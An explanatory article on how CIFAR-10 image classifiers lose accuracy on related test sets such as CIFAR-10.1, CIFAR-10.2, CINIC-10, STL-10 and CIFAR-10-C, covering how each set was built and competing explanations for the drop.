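# Training on One Image Distribution and Testing on Another: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1, STL-10 and Adversarial Inputs

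## The test sets and what they change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It is built from a model, now usually a neural network, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the model by running labelled pictures through it and changing the weights until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled pictures that were not used in training.

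CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, is one of the standard datasets for this work. Good networks classify more than 95% of its test pictures correctly, but they do worse on new photographs of the same ten classes, even when the people collecting them try hard to copy the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found drops of 3 to 15 percentage points on one such test set. Other test sets differ more from CIFAR-10, using photographs from a different collection or adding artificial fog and blur. What a drop in accuracy means depends on how the test pictures differ from the training pictures, which varies a good deal between test sets.

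### Accuracy on two distributions

Statisticians treat labelled pictures as random draws from a distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. One can think of $D$ as an endless supply of labelled photographs, some kinds more common than others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, define the population loss of a classifier $f$ as its chance of error on a fresh draw:

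$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws from $D$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on $D$ is $1 - L_D(f)$. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because nobody has the whole of $D$. A test set of $n$ pictures gives an estimate:

$$L_{\text{test}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

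The estimate has sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For a model that gets 90% of 2,000 pictures right, Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. For a model with accuracy near 93% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the interval is about plus or minus half a percentage point.

The estimate is trustworthy only if the model does not depend on the test pictures. A researcher who tries many models and keeps the one with the best test score makes the chosen model depend on them slightly. Researchers across the field had been doing this with CIFAR-10's test set for years, which is why Recht and colleagues wanted a new one.

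Studying a change of distribution takes a second distribution, $D'$. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, train models on samples from $D$ and write the expected loss in a form that covers any way of scoring a single answer:

$$\ell_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then its average over $D$, $\ell_D(f)$, is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which researchers estimate on held-out images from $D$. The average over $D'$, whose images have the same class labels, is the model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Many papers call $D$ the source and $D'$ the target.

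Nobody has written down the distribution $D$ of CIFAR-10, so in practice $D$ is whatever the collection procedure yields, which depends on certain search engines in certain years, a list of keywords, and some students with an instruction sheet. Collecting more images at the outset and splitting them at random would have given a clean second ID test set. Nobody had a reason to do that when CIFAR-10 was made, so every later test set is OOD to some degree.

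### How CIFAR-10 came out of Tiny Images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman had assembled at MIT and New York University. Torralba and colleagues entered roughly 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, into several internet search engines. They kept between about 1,000 and 2,500 results per noun, each at 32 by 32 pixels. Recht and colleagues note that many of the images do not clearly show what their keyword names, or do not show it at all.

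CIFAR-10 was meant to be a clean subset of the Tiny Images dataset. For each class, its makers gathered keywords by following WordNet's links from a general term to narrower ones, such as from "truck" to "fire truck". They paid students to pick out suitable images under written guidelines, one of which ruled out pictures containing two objects of the class. Then they checked the students' labels themselves and compared images pixel by pixel to find and remove near-duplicates.

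CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The test set has exactly 1,000 images from each class, and accuracy on it is ID accuracy because those images were selected at random.

The class names don't fully show what each class includes. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The mix of images within a class can also be unexpected. When Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its Tiny Images keyword, the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" was third. A new test set full of ordinary airliners would have the same label but would test a classifier on rather different images.

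### Repeating the procedure: CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2

A dataset reproduction is a new test set made by repeating the original collection and labelling procedure. For CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues returned to Tiny Images, which still had unused images for every CIFAR-10 keyword. They listed the 25 most common keywords for each class, and these 250 keywords account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out rarer keywords because a test set with many of them would be harder for reasons unrelated to the study's question.

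Two of the authors then divided the work as the students and researchers had done. For each keyword, one looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and chose similar candidates from the remaining pictures, following the original instruction sheet. The other reviewed about 9,000 candidates and threw out those that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. They sampled the new set from the rest, matching CIFAR-10's keyword proportions. They removed near-duplicates within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, checking the ten nearest neighbours of every new image by eye. They ran no classifier on the new images until the collection was finished, so that no model's mistakes could influence which pictures they included.

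modestyachts' *CIFAR-10.1* (2018), the code repository through which the authors released the data, contains two versions. Version v4 has 2,021 images and a slight class imbalance (ships make up 8% of it instead of 10%), and the main results of the 2018 paper rest on it. Version v6 has exactly 2,000 images, balanced across the classes, and is the one the authors recommend for new work. The two share more than 90% of their images and give very similar accuracies, so a comparison across papers that used different versions is not badly off.

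CIFAR-10.1 thus keeps CIFAR-10's image source, picture size and written instructions, and nearly the same keyword mix. The annotators and their judgement on borderline pictures changed. The pool also changed slightly, because the new annotator could choose only pictures that were not already in CIFAR-10. Scarcity was rarely a problem, though. The annotator had to go through every available image for only one keyword, "alley cat", which makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10.

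*CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, introduced a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, again drawn from Tiny Images but with different annotators. It has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The training set lets researchers run the experiment in reverse, training on the reproduction and testing on the original. Most uses need only the 2,000 test images, and at that size a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two models is within sampling noise.

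A third reproduction of this kind may never be made, because the makers of Tiny Images took the collection offline in mid-2020. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it contained racist and sexist labels, including a slur attached to nearly 2,000 images, and pornographic pictures taken without consent. In a statement reprinted by TNW (2020), the makers said the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for manual inspection to guarantee a clean version. They said it would not return and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

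The published procedure for building CIFAR-10.1 starts with downloading Tiny Images, which its makers have asked researchers not to use. Substituting another collection would change the image source, which is the main thing a reproduction is supposed to hold fixed. CIFAR-10.2 lists each picture's index in Tiny Images, but that collection is no longer offered. CIFAR-10.2's 10,000 training pictures appear to be the only remaining source of reproduction images beyond the two test sets, and they can serve as extra test data for any model that has not trained on them.

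### Pictures from ImageNet: CINIC-10 and STL-10

A test set can change the image source while keeping the same classes. For CIFAR-10, the new source has mostly been ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs organised, like Tiny Images, by WordNet terms. ImageNet pictures are much larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so they must be shrunk before a CIFAR-10 model can take them as input.

CINIC-10 is the larger of the two sets that draw on ImageNet. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was made. The team found the ImageNet categories that correspond to each CIFAR-10 class, reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and drew 21,000 at random per class, because the smallest class, truck, had 21,939. They then mixed these 210,000 pictures with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and split the total into training, validation and test sets of 90,000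 each.

CINIC-10's mix of sources can mislead anyone measuring a shift. The released test part contains the whole CIFAR-10 test set, another 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 *training* set, and 70,000 images from ImageNet. Scoring a CIFAR-10 model on all 90,000 would overstate its accuracy under the shift, because the model trained on 10,000 of them and another 10,000 are ordinary ID test images. File names record where each image came from, so the CIFAR-10 images are easy to remove, and Miller and colleagues keep only the 70,000 from ImageNet. If a paper reports "accuracy on CINIC-10" without mentioning this step, readers can't tell which images it used.

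Darlow and colleagues compared the colour intensities of the two halves and found them very similar, though not identical, so crude differences in brightness are unlikely to fully explain any drop in accuracy. Other differences are more visible. The ImageNet images are noisier and less reliably cropped and centred, and their class boundaries are different, so some of the images labelled "deer" show cows and goats. When a CIFAR-10 model doesn't classify a goat as a "deer", this counts as an error in its OOD accuracy even though the label is wrong.

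STL-10 is older and had a different purpose. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used it to study learning from few labels, with only 100 labelled examples per class in each training run and a large set of unlabelled images. The full dataset has 500 training and 800 test images per class (5,000 and 8,000 in all), plus 100,000 unlabelled images (Coates, Lee and Ng, *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset*). All are 96 by 96 pixels, nine times the area of a CIFAR-10 image, and the labelled ones come from labelled ImageNet examples.

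Coates and colleagues shrank the STL-10 images to 32 by 32 pixels and reached 51.5% accuracy, against 77.9% for the same kind of system on CIFAR-10. They attributed the lower score to the small number of labels. The difference is not an effect of distribution shift, because the system was both trained and tested on STL-10. STL-10 tests shift only when the training labels come from CIFAR-10.

STL-10 has a monkey class and no frog class, so it shares only nine classes with CIFAR-10 ("car" in STL-10 corresponds to "automobile"). Miller and colleagues drop the monkeys and pool the labelled training and test images, which gives 9 × 1,300 = 11,700 test images. The official test split alone would give 9 × 800 = 7,200. Evaluators must also decide whether to let a ten-class CIFAR-10 model predict "frog", which is always wrong for an STL-10 image. Excluding that prediction can raise accuracy but never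 lower it. For a fair comparison, the ID accuracy should also be computed on the nine shared classes, which leaves 9,000 of CIFAR-10's test images.

### Computed corruptions: CIFAR-10-C

The remaining test set, CIFAR-10-C, contains only altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made it with image-processing routines that add effects such as noise, motion blur, fog and snow. Miller and colleagues describe 19 such corruptions at five levels of severity, which makes 95 altered versions of the test set.

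Corrupting an image with a formula leaves its subject, label and framing unchanged, and the clean version of every image is available, so one can compare a model's answers to the two versions. None of the photographic test sets allows this comparison. However, the corrupted images are less realistic. Fog added to a small image by a formula differs from real fog in a photograph, and a model could learn to handle only the formula's version.

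| Test set | Images for testing a CIFAR-10 model | Same as in CIFAR-10 | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,021 (v4) or 2,000 (v6) | Tiny Images source, instructions, common keywords and their proportions | annotators; images left over after CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2,000, with 10,000 more for training | Tiny Images source, collection procedure | annotators, who also differ from those of CIFAR-10.1 |
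| CINIC-10, ImageNet part | 70,000 | names of the ten classes, picture size | image source, cropping, some class contents |
| STL-10, nine shared classes | 11,700, or 7,200 from the official test part | names of nine classes | image source; original size of 96 by 96 pixels |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 per corruption and severity | the photographs and their labels | pixel values, by a fixed computation |

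### Shifted images, unknown classes and attackers

All the sets in the table test whether a model still gives the right label when images of the classes it was trained on look different from the training images. People often confuse this question with two others, partly because the questions share some terms.

Detecting unknown classes, called "OOD detection", is a separate task from classifying shifted images of known classes. In detection, the image shows something outside the list of labels, and the model should flag it. For example, CIFAR-10 has no monkey class, so a study of OOD accuracy excludes the monkey images in STL-10, while a study of detection could use them as test cases. A model that does well at one task may do badly at the other. It might label every shifted photograph of a dog correctly and also call every monkey a dog with full confidence.

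An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a particular model misclassifies it. The alteration is chosen for that model, whereas the fog in CIFAR-10-C is the same for every model tested.

OOD accuracy is an average over pictures drawn from $D'$, which nobody chose to make a model fail. Robust accuracy, the matching measure for attacks, depends on the worst alteration the limit allows. Recht and colleagues are explicit that the shift in CIFAR-10.1 is not adversarial. ImageNet-A, which Miller and colleagues include among their ImageNet tests, falls between the two cases. Its makers downloaded photographs and, without altering the pixels, selected those that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

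### What a method may use in training

Two methods tested on the same STL-10 images can have had access to very different amounts of data. The strictest setting allows only source images, here the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images, and withholds the target images until the final scoring. Training on altered copies of the source images is fair in this setting because it adds no new photographs. Its fairness is doubtful when the test set is CIFAR-10-C and the alterations resemble the corruptions in it.

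A looser setting adds unlabelled target images. Domain adaptation trains on them alongside the labelled source images, while test-time training updates the model on the test images themselves, before or while it predicts their labels. For STL-10, "unlabelled target images" can mean either the labelled images with their labels hidden or the official set of 100,000 unlabelled images, which Coates and colleagues took from a broader distribution that includes bears, rabbits, trains and buses. Even hiding the labels leaves some label information if the monkeys have been removed beforehand, because every target image is then guaranteed to belong to one of the source classes.

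The third setting allows pretraining on outside data. The model first trains on another large dataset and may then train on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues test CLIP and networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, can classify CIFAR-10 images without having trained on them.

A test set may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on data beyond CIFAR-10. CINIC-10's new images and all of STL-10's labelled images come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from the same source, possibly from larger versions of the same photographs. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have a similar problem because all their images are in Tiny Images, which also supplied extra training data for some of the models that Miller and colleagues evaluate. Unless the test images were filtered out of that training data, a high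 score on either set could partly reflect memorization.

Labelled target pictures can also influence the model indirectly in any of these settings. A researcher who chooses the learning rate, or when to stop training, based on accuracy on the target test set has used its labels, even if the training code never read them.

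## Why accuracy falls on CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10.1 as close as possible to CIFAR-10's own test set, but every classifier they ran on it still lost accuracy. ResNet-110, a widely used 110-layer network, fell from 93.5% on the old test set to 85.2% on the new one, so its error rate more than doubled.

Researchers had spent almost ten years tuning networks against the same 10,000 test pictures, so the old scores may have been too high. Or the new pictures may differ from the old ones in some way that their collectors missed. Recht and colleagues think the pictures differ, and the evidence mostly supports them, although one of their main arguments is weaker than it looks. It is still unclear what the difference is.

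### The experiment and its result

Most steps in the collection procedure guard against an uninteresting explanation for a drop in accuracy. Matching the keywords keeps the mix of subjects within each class nearly fixed. For example, pictures filed under "stealth bomber" make up 0.92% of the original test set and 0.94% of the new one. Removing near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures keeps a network from gaining accuracy through memorization.

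CIFAR-10.1 was also kept small to avoid making it harder by accident. Some keywords had few suitable pictures left in Tiny Images, so a larger set would have forced the annotator to accept more doubtful ones.

"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" (2018) reports the accuracy of 30 classifiers on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1. Most were convolutional networks whose code other researchers had published, and a few used an older method that trains only a final layer on top of random filters. Weaker classifiers generally lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. An AlexNet, an early kind of convolutional network, fell from 82.0% to 68.9%. The best of the 30, a Shake-Shake network trained with Cutout (which blanks out a square of each training picture), fell from 97.1% to 93.0%.

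Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added newer networks and repeated the exercise on ImageNet. Their best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. A straight line summarises the CIFAR-10 results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

For ResNet-110, the linear fit gives an accuracy of 85.3% on CIFAR-10.1, almost exactly the measured value. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76, so a network that is one point better on the old test set tends to be about 1.7 points better on the new one. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Miller and colleagues later found a strong correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets across many other shifts.

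### Luck, overfitting or a different distribution

Let $S$ be CIFAR-10's test set, $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ the distributions behind them. With $L$ standing for a model's error, Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

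This equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. The adaptivity gap is how much the old test set understates the model's error on new pictures from the same distribution, after researchers have spent years tuning models against that set. The distribution gap is the extra error caused by moving from $D$ to $D'$. Sampling error is due to chance in which roughly 2,000 pictures were selected for the new set.

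Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points, while the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 1.2 points on the new set and narrower on the old one. Even for the best network, which lost only 2.9 points, the two intervals are far apart (98.1% to 98.6% on the old set, 94.5% to 96.4% on the new). All the classifiers lost accuracy, but this is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because they were all tested on the same images.

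The case against overfitting rests on the slope of the line. Later networks lead earlier ones by more on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. The Shake-Shake network, for example, beats ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10.1. Overfitting should have shrunk that lead, because later networks come out of more rounds of tuning against the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and any advantage from inflated scores should vanish on new pictures. If neither luck nor overfitting explains the drop, only the distribution gap remains.

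A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. Good classifiers all score near 100% on an easy test, and a harder test spreads their scores further apart. The slope could therefore be well above 1 even if overfitting had cancelled some of the later networks' gains. Recht and colleagues also concede that tuning might have raised every model's score on the original test by roughly the same amount, which would not change the slope.

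Their cross-validation experiment is evidence against such inflation from tuning, although they ran it to see whether testing on several splits of CIFAR-10 would have predicted the drop. They divided the 50,000 training pictures into five parts. Each time, they held out one part for testing and trained on the other four together with the old test set, so the amount of training data stayed the same. If tuning had inflated scores on the old test pictures by, say, two points, scores on the held-out parts should have been about two points lower. But a Wide ResNet scored 95.7% on the old test set and between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five held-out parts, compared with 89.7% on CIFAR-10.1. A VGG network and the Shake-Shake network showed the same pattern.

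The held-out parts are not perfectly clean, because researchers sometimes tune on pictures set aside from the training set, but that is unlikely to have inflated all five scores by just the right amount. These scores seem to be better evidence against overfitting than the slope.

Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why years of tuning caused so little overfitting to the test set. Researchers may interact with the test set in too limited a way to fit it closely. Networks trained by the usual methods on the same data may also be so similar that choosing among them leaves little room for overfitting. The convolutional networks did share many errors on CIFAR-10, but the experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

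### Duplicates, settings and extra training

Near-duplicates of training pictures in the original CIFAR-10 test set could explain some of the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues found about 800 test pictures, 8% of the set, that they would have removed for being too similar to training pictures. They counted two pictures as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, even with a different zoom or colour scale. Most classifiers get 99% to 100% of the near-duplicates right, which raises their accuracy on the original test set.

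One can work out by how much. Take a model with 93% accuracy on the whole old test set, and suppose that it gets every near-duplicate right:

$$0.93 = 0.92 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{true}} + 0.08 \cdot 1.0$$

This gives an accuracy of about 92.4% on the remaining pictures, so near-duplicates add about 0.6 points to such a model's accuracy. The paper's estimate is that they could explain at most one point of the drop.

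They also tested whether accuracy fell because the training settings had been chosen to suit the original test images. They retrained a VGG network with different learning rates, amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They tried all 175 combinations of seven learning rates and five values for each of the other two settings. The best combination raised accuracy on the new set from 85.25% to 85.84%. Part of that gain may be luck, since they chose that combination by its score on the same set of about 2,000 images.

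The shortage of ships in version v4 matters even less. On the exactly balanced version, weaker models gain around 0.3 points, and the best network's drop stays the same. Together, the duplicates, the settings and the class balance explain roughly 1.5 of the eight points that a typical VGG or ResNet loses.

Another experiment looks like a direct test of whether the distribution changed. The VGG network was retrained with 1,010 of the new pictures added to its training set, then tested on the other 1,011. If the new pictures differ from the old ones in some learnable way, training on some of them should improve accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose from 84.9% without the extra pictures to 85.06% with one random half and 85.36% with another. In 2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* took this as further evidence that there was no large distribution shift.

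But the test is too weak to show much. The 1,010 new pictures were added to 50,000 others and made up only 2% of the training data. With 1,011 test pictures, the confidence interval is also about plus or minus two points, so a real improvement of one point could easily go unnoticed. Recht and colleagues noted in 2019 that the network may also have been unable to learn the new distribution. And if the new pictures are blurrier or more awkwardly posed than the old ones, training on a thousand of them may not make the next thousand much easier. The drop in accuracy could then come entirely from the pictures, and the experiment would still show almost no improvement.

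### A mixture of easy and hard pictures

How could such a small change in the pictures cost eight points and yet leave the ranking of the classifiers almost intact? Recht and colleagues offered a simple model in 2018. Suppose that both test sets contain the same two kinds of picture, easy and hard, in different proportions. A classifier gets a share $e$ of the easy pictures wrong and $\kappa$ times that share of the hard ones. If hard pictures make up a share $h$ of the test set, then

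$$\text{error} = (1-h)\,e + h\,\kappa e = e\,\big[1 + h(\kappa - 1)\big]$$

Suppose a network gets 2% of easy pictures and 50% of hard pictures wrong, so $\kappa = 25$. In a test set with 10% hard pictures, its error is $0.90 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 50 = 6.8\%$. If the share of hard pictures rises to 27%, its error becomes $0.73 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 50 = 14.96\%$. Its accuracy falls from 93.2% to about 85.0%, close to the drop for ResNet-110, even though the new set contains no new kind of picture.

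The model also explains why the ranking survives. A better network has a smaller $e$, and $e$ multiplies the error on both sets. Dividing one error by the other makes $e$ disappear:

$$\frac{\text{error}_{\text{new}}}{\text{error}_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{1 + h'(\kappa-1)}{1 + h(\kappa-1)}$$

where $h'$ is the share of hard pictures in the new set. In the example the ratio is $14.96 / 6.8 = 2.2$, and it should be 2.2 for every classifier. In terms of accuracy this is a straight line through 100% on both axes. (The last line of the published derivation leaves out a constant, without which the line would pass through zero instead.)

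The ratio of errors on the new set to errors on the old set tends to rise with accuracy. AlexNet made 1.7 times as many errors on the new set, ResNet-110 2.3 times as many, and the best network of 2019 2.8 times as many. The rise is uneven. The highest ratio in the 2018 study is 3.1, for a network called DARC with 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the Shake-Shake network with Cutout has a ratio of 2.4. But the rise is too large to blame on noise. With AlexNet's ratio, the best network of 2019 would have scored about 97.2% on the new set, which is above the top of its confidence interval. The fitted line also implies a rising ratio, since it predicts 96.3% on the new set for a classifier that is perfect on the old one.

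The value of $\kappa$ can't be the same for every classifier. If it were, AlexNet's 18% error on the old test set would imply, with the numbers in the example, that it gets 132% of the hard pictures wrong. A weak classifier already fails on most of the hard pictures, so adding more of them cannot increase its errors by as large a factor as a strong classifier's.

The model that Recht and colleagues proposed in 2019 avoids this. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy $\alpha$ is

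$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\Phi(s-\tau)\big] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

This holds because $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ falls below $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$.

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to an accuracy puts it on what statisticians call the probit scale. Two test sets with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$ then give a straight line:

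$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{orig}}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \quad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The simplest case is a new test set that is harder on average but just as varied. Then $u = 1$, and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. A loss of 0.45 fits the published accuracies much better than a fixed error ratio does:

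| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New error ÷ old error | CIFAR-10.1, if the ratio is always 2.2 | CIFAR-10.1, if the probit loss is always 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 1.7 | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 | 68.3% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet with data augmentation | 88.5% | 77.5% | 2.0 | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 | 85.7% | 85.6% |
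| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 2.4 | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Best network of 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 | 96.5% | 95.5% |

All seven predictions in the last column fall within the confidence intervals of the measured accuracies. This is limited evidence for the model, because the value 0.45 comes from the same results and some other networks fit worse. For example, the model predicts about 91.5% for DARC, which scored 89.5%. Recht and colleagues present both models as illustrations of how a straight line could arise, not as the true explanation.

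The probit figures help assess overfitting. If tuning accounted for more of later networks' scores on the original test set, we would expect those networks to lose more on the probit scale. AlexNet loses 0.42 and the best network of 2019 loses 0.45, a very small difference for two networks so far apart in accuracy.

### Harder, or merely different?

Both models assume that the new pictures are harder. The pictures might instead be unlike the training pictures but no harder for a classifier trained on the right data. In that case, collecting more varied training pictures should fix the drop in accuracy. It might do little if the new pictures are too blurry or too oddly framed to recognize.

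*Harder or Different?*, by Lu and colleagues, introduced CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of CIFAR-10 that includes 10,000 training pictures. These allow a much stronger version of the retraining experiment, in which one network trains on them, another trains on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, and both are tested on both test sets. If CIFAR-10.2 is merely different, each network should do better on pictures from its own source. If it is harder, both networks should do worse on it, including the one that trained on it.

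Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a picture came from the original CIFAR-10 test set or from CIFAR-10.1. They used 1,600 pictures from each set for training and 400 from each for testing. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have done no better than chance.

This result doesn't show that the sets are practically the same, because an eight-point drop in accuracy doesn't require them to look very different. Suppose someone guesses "new" whenever ResNet-110 misclassifies a picture and "old" whenever it gets the picture right. The guesses are correct for 14.8% of the new pictures and 93.5% of the old ones, an average of 54.2%. A difference big enough to cause the whole drop could therefore be nearly invisible in any single picture, and the experiment was too small to tell 54% from 50% reliably.

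Statistical tests that pool many pictures are much more sensitive. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of pictures within each set to the similarity of pictures across the two sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(X,X') + k(Y,Y') - 2k(X,Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are pictures from one set, $Y$ and $Y'$ are pictures from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel and the result is zero. They scored similarity with a network trained on ImageNet, without labels, to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They then pooled the two sets, split the pool at random 500 times, and checked how often a random split produced a discrepancy as large as the one between the original sets.

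They repeated the test on 100 different samples, using a threshold with a 5% false positive rate. With 1,000 or 2,000 pictures from each set, the test detected a difference every time. With 200 pictures it did so 70% of the time, and with 50 only 15%. The best earlier method in their comparison detected a difference 74% of the time with 2,000 pictures, although it did not use ImageNet.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that the distributions differ and that this is probably the main reason for the drop in accuracy. Their evidence for a difference is convincing, even though the 100 samples overlap heavily because CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 pictures. But the test doesn't show that the difference causes most of the drop. Recht and colleagues left out rare keywords and removed near-duplicates more strictly than CIFAR-10's makers had. A sensitive enough test would detect either change,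 though neither lowered accuracy much.

An MMD test also gives a single number for the whole set, so it doesn't show which pictures are responsible for a difference. *AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-sample test for scientific data that also looks for the regions where the data deviate most from a reference set. Finding such regions in CIFAR-10.1 would be more useful than confirming again that it differs from CIFAR-10.

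If the new pictures were harder in themselves, people should find them harder too. Recht and colleagues tested this by asking nine graduate students to label the pictures that the most classifiers had got wrong, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one, in random order. The students averaged about 77% on the old pictures and 78% on the new. Four did better on the old pictures and five on the new. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that the new pictures are harder only for the trained models, though they called the study preliminary.

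The study is small, and its pictures are an unusual selection. Each student's score on the 115 new pictures is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. More importantly, those pictures make up less than 6% of the new test set, and ResNet-110 gets 14.8% of the set wrong. Pictures that the students never saw must therefore account for at least nine percentage points of that error rate. These pictures are of middling difficulty, and the students might have found them slightly harder than their counterparts in the old set, or no harder.

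Wrong labels could also lower accuracy, since even a perfect classifier is marked wrong on a mislabelled picture. *Deephys* (2023) examines the roughly ten-point drop on CIFAR-10.2 by comparing the pictures that individual neurons in a network respond to. It reports that the neurons respond to nearly the same features in both datasets, but that CIFAR-10.2 contains many mislabelled and difficult pictures. Bad labels cannot explain most of the drop on CIFAR-10.1, because the best network disagrees with only 4.5% of that dataset's labels. When its creators inspected the pictures that most classifiers got wrong, they found all of them valid and recognisable.

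The best evidence that annotators' choices can cause a drop of this size comes from the ImageNet half of the 2019 study. The researchers asked at least ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each candidate picture showed a given class. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect pictures by hand. On the set of pictures that workers had selected most often, with an average selection rate of 93%, classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet pictures. They scored 3.2 points lower on a set with an average rate of 85%, and 11.8 points lower on one with an average of 73%. Changing how strictly correctly labelled pictures were selected therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points.

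Oddly, the 11.8-point drop occurred on the set that had been matched to the original, whose pictures had an average selection rate of 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the replication process introduced a bias and that the drop may come from remaining differences in selection rates. With only about ten workers per picture, a measured rate is a rough estimate. A picture selected by seven out of ten workers might be selected by only 60% of all workers, and matching on such estimates can fill a new test set with pictures that are less clear than their measured rates indicate.

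For CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues also suspect small variations in human annotation. If the two authors who chose the pictures were slightly more lenient than the students and researchers who made CIFAR-10, they would have accepted more of the difficult pictures. To check this, the same people would have to rate pictures from both test sets, including those of middling difficulty.

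## Predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy

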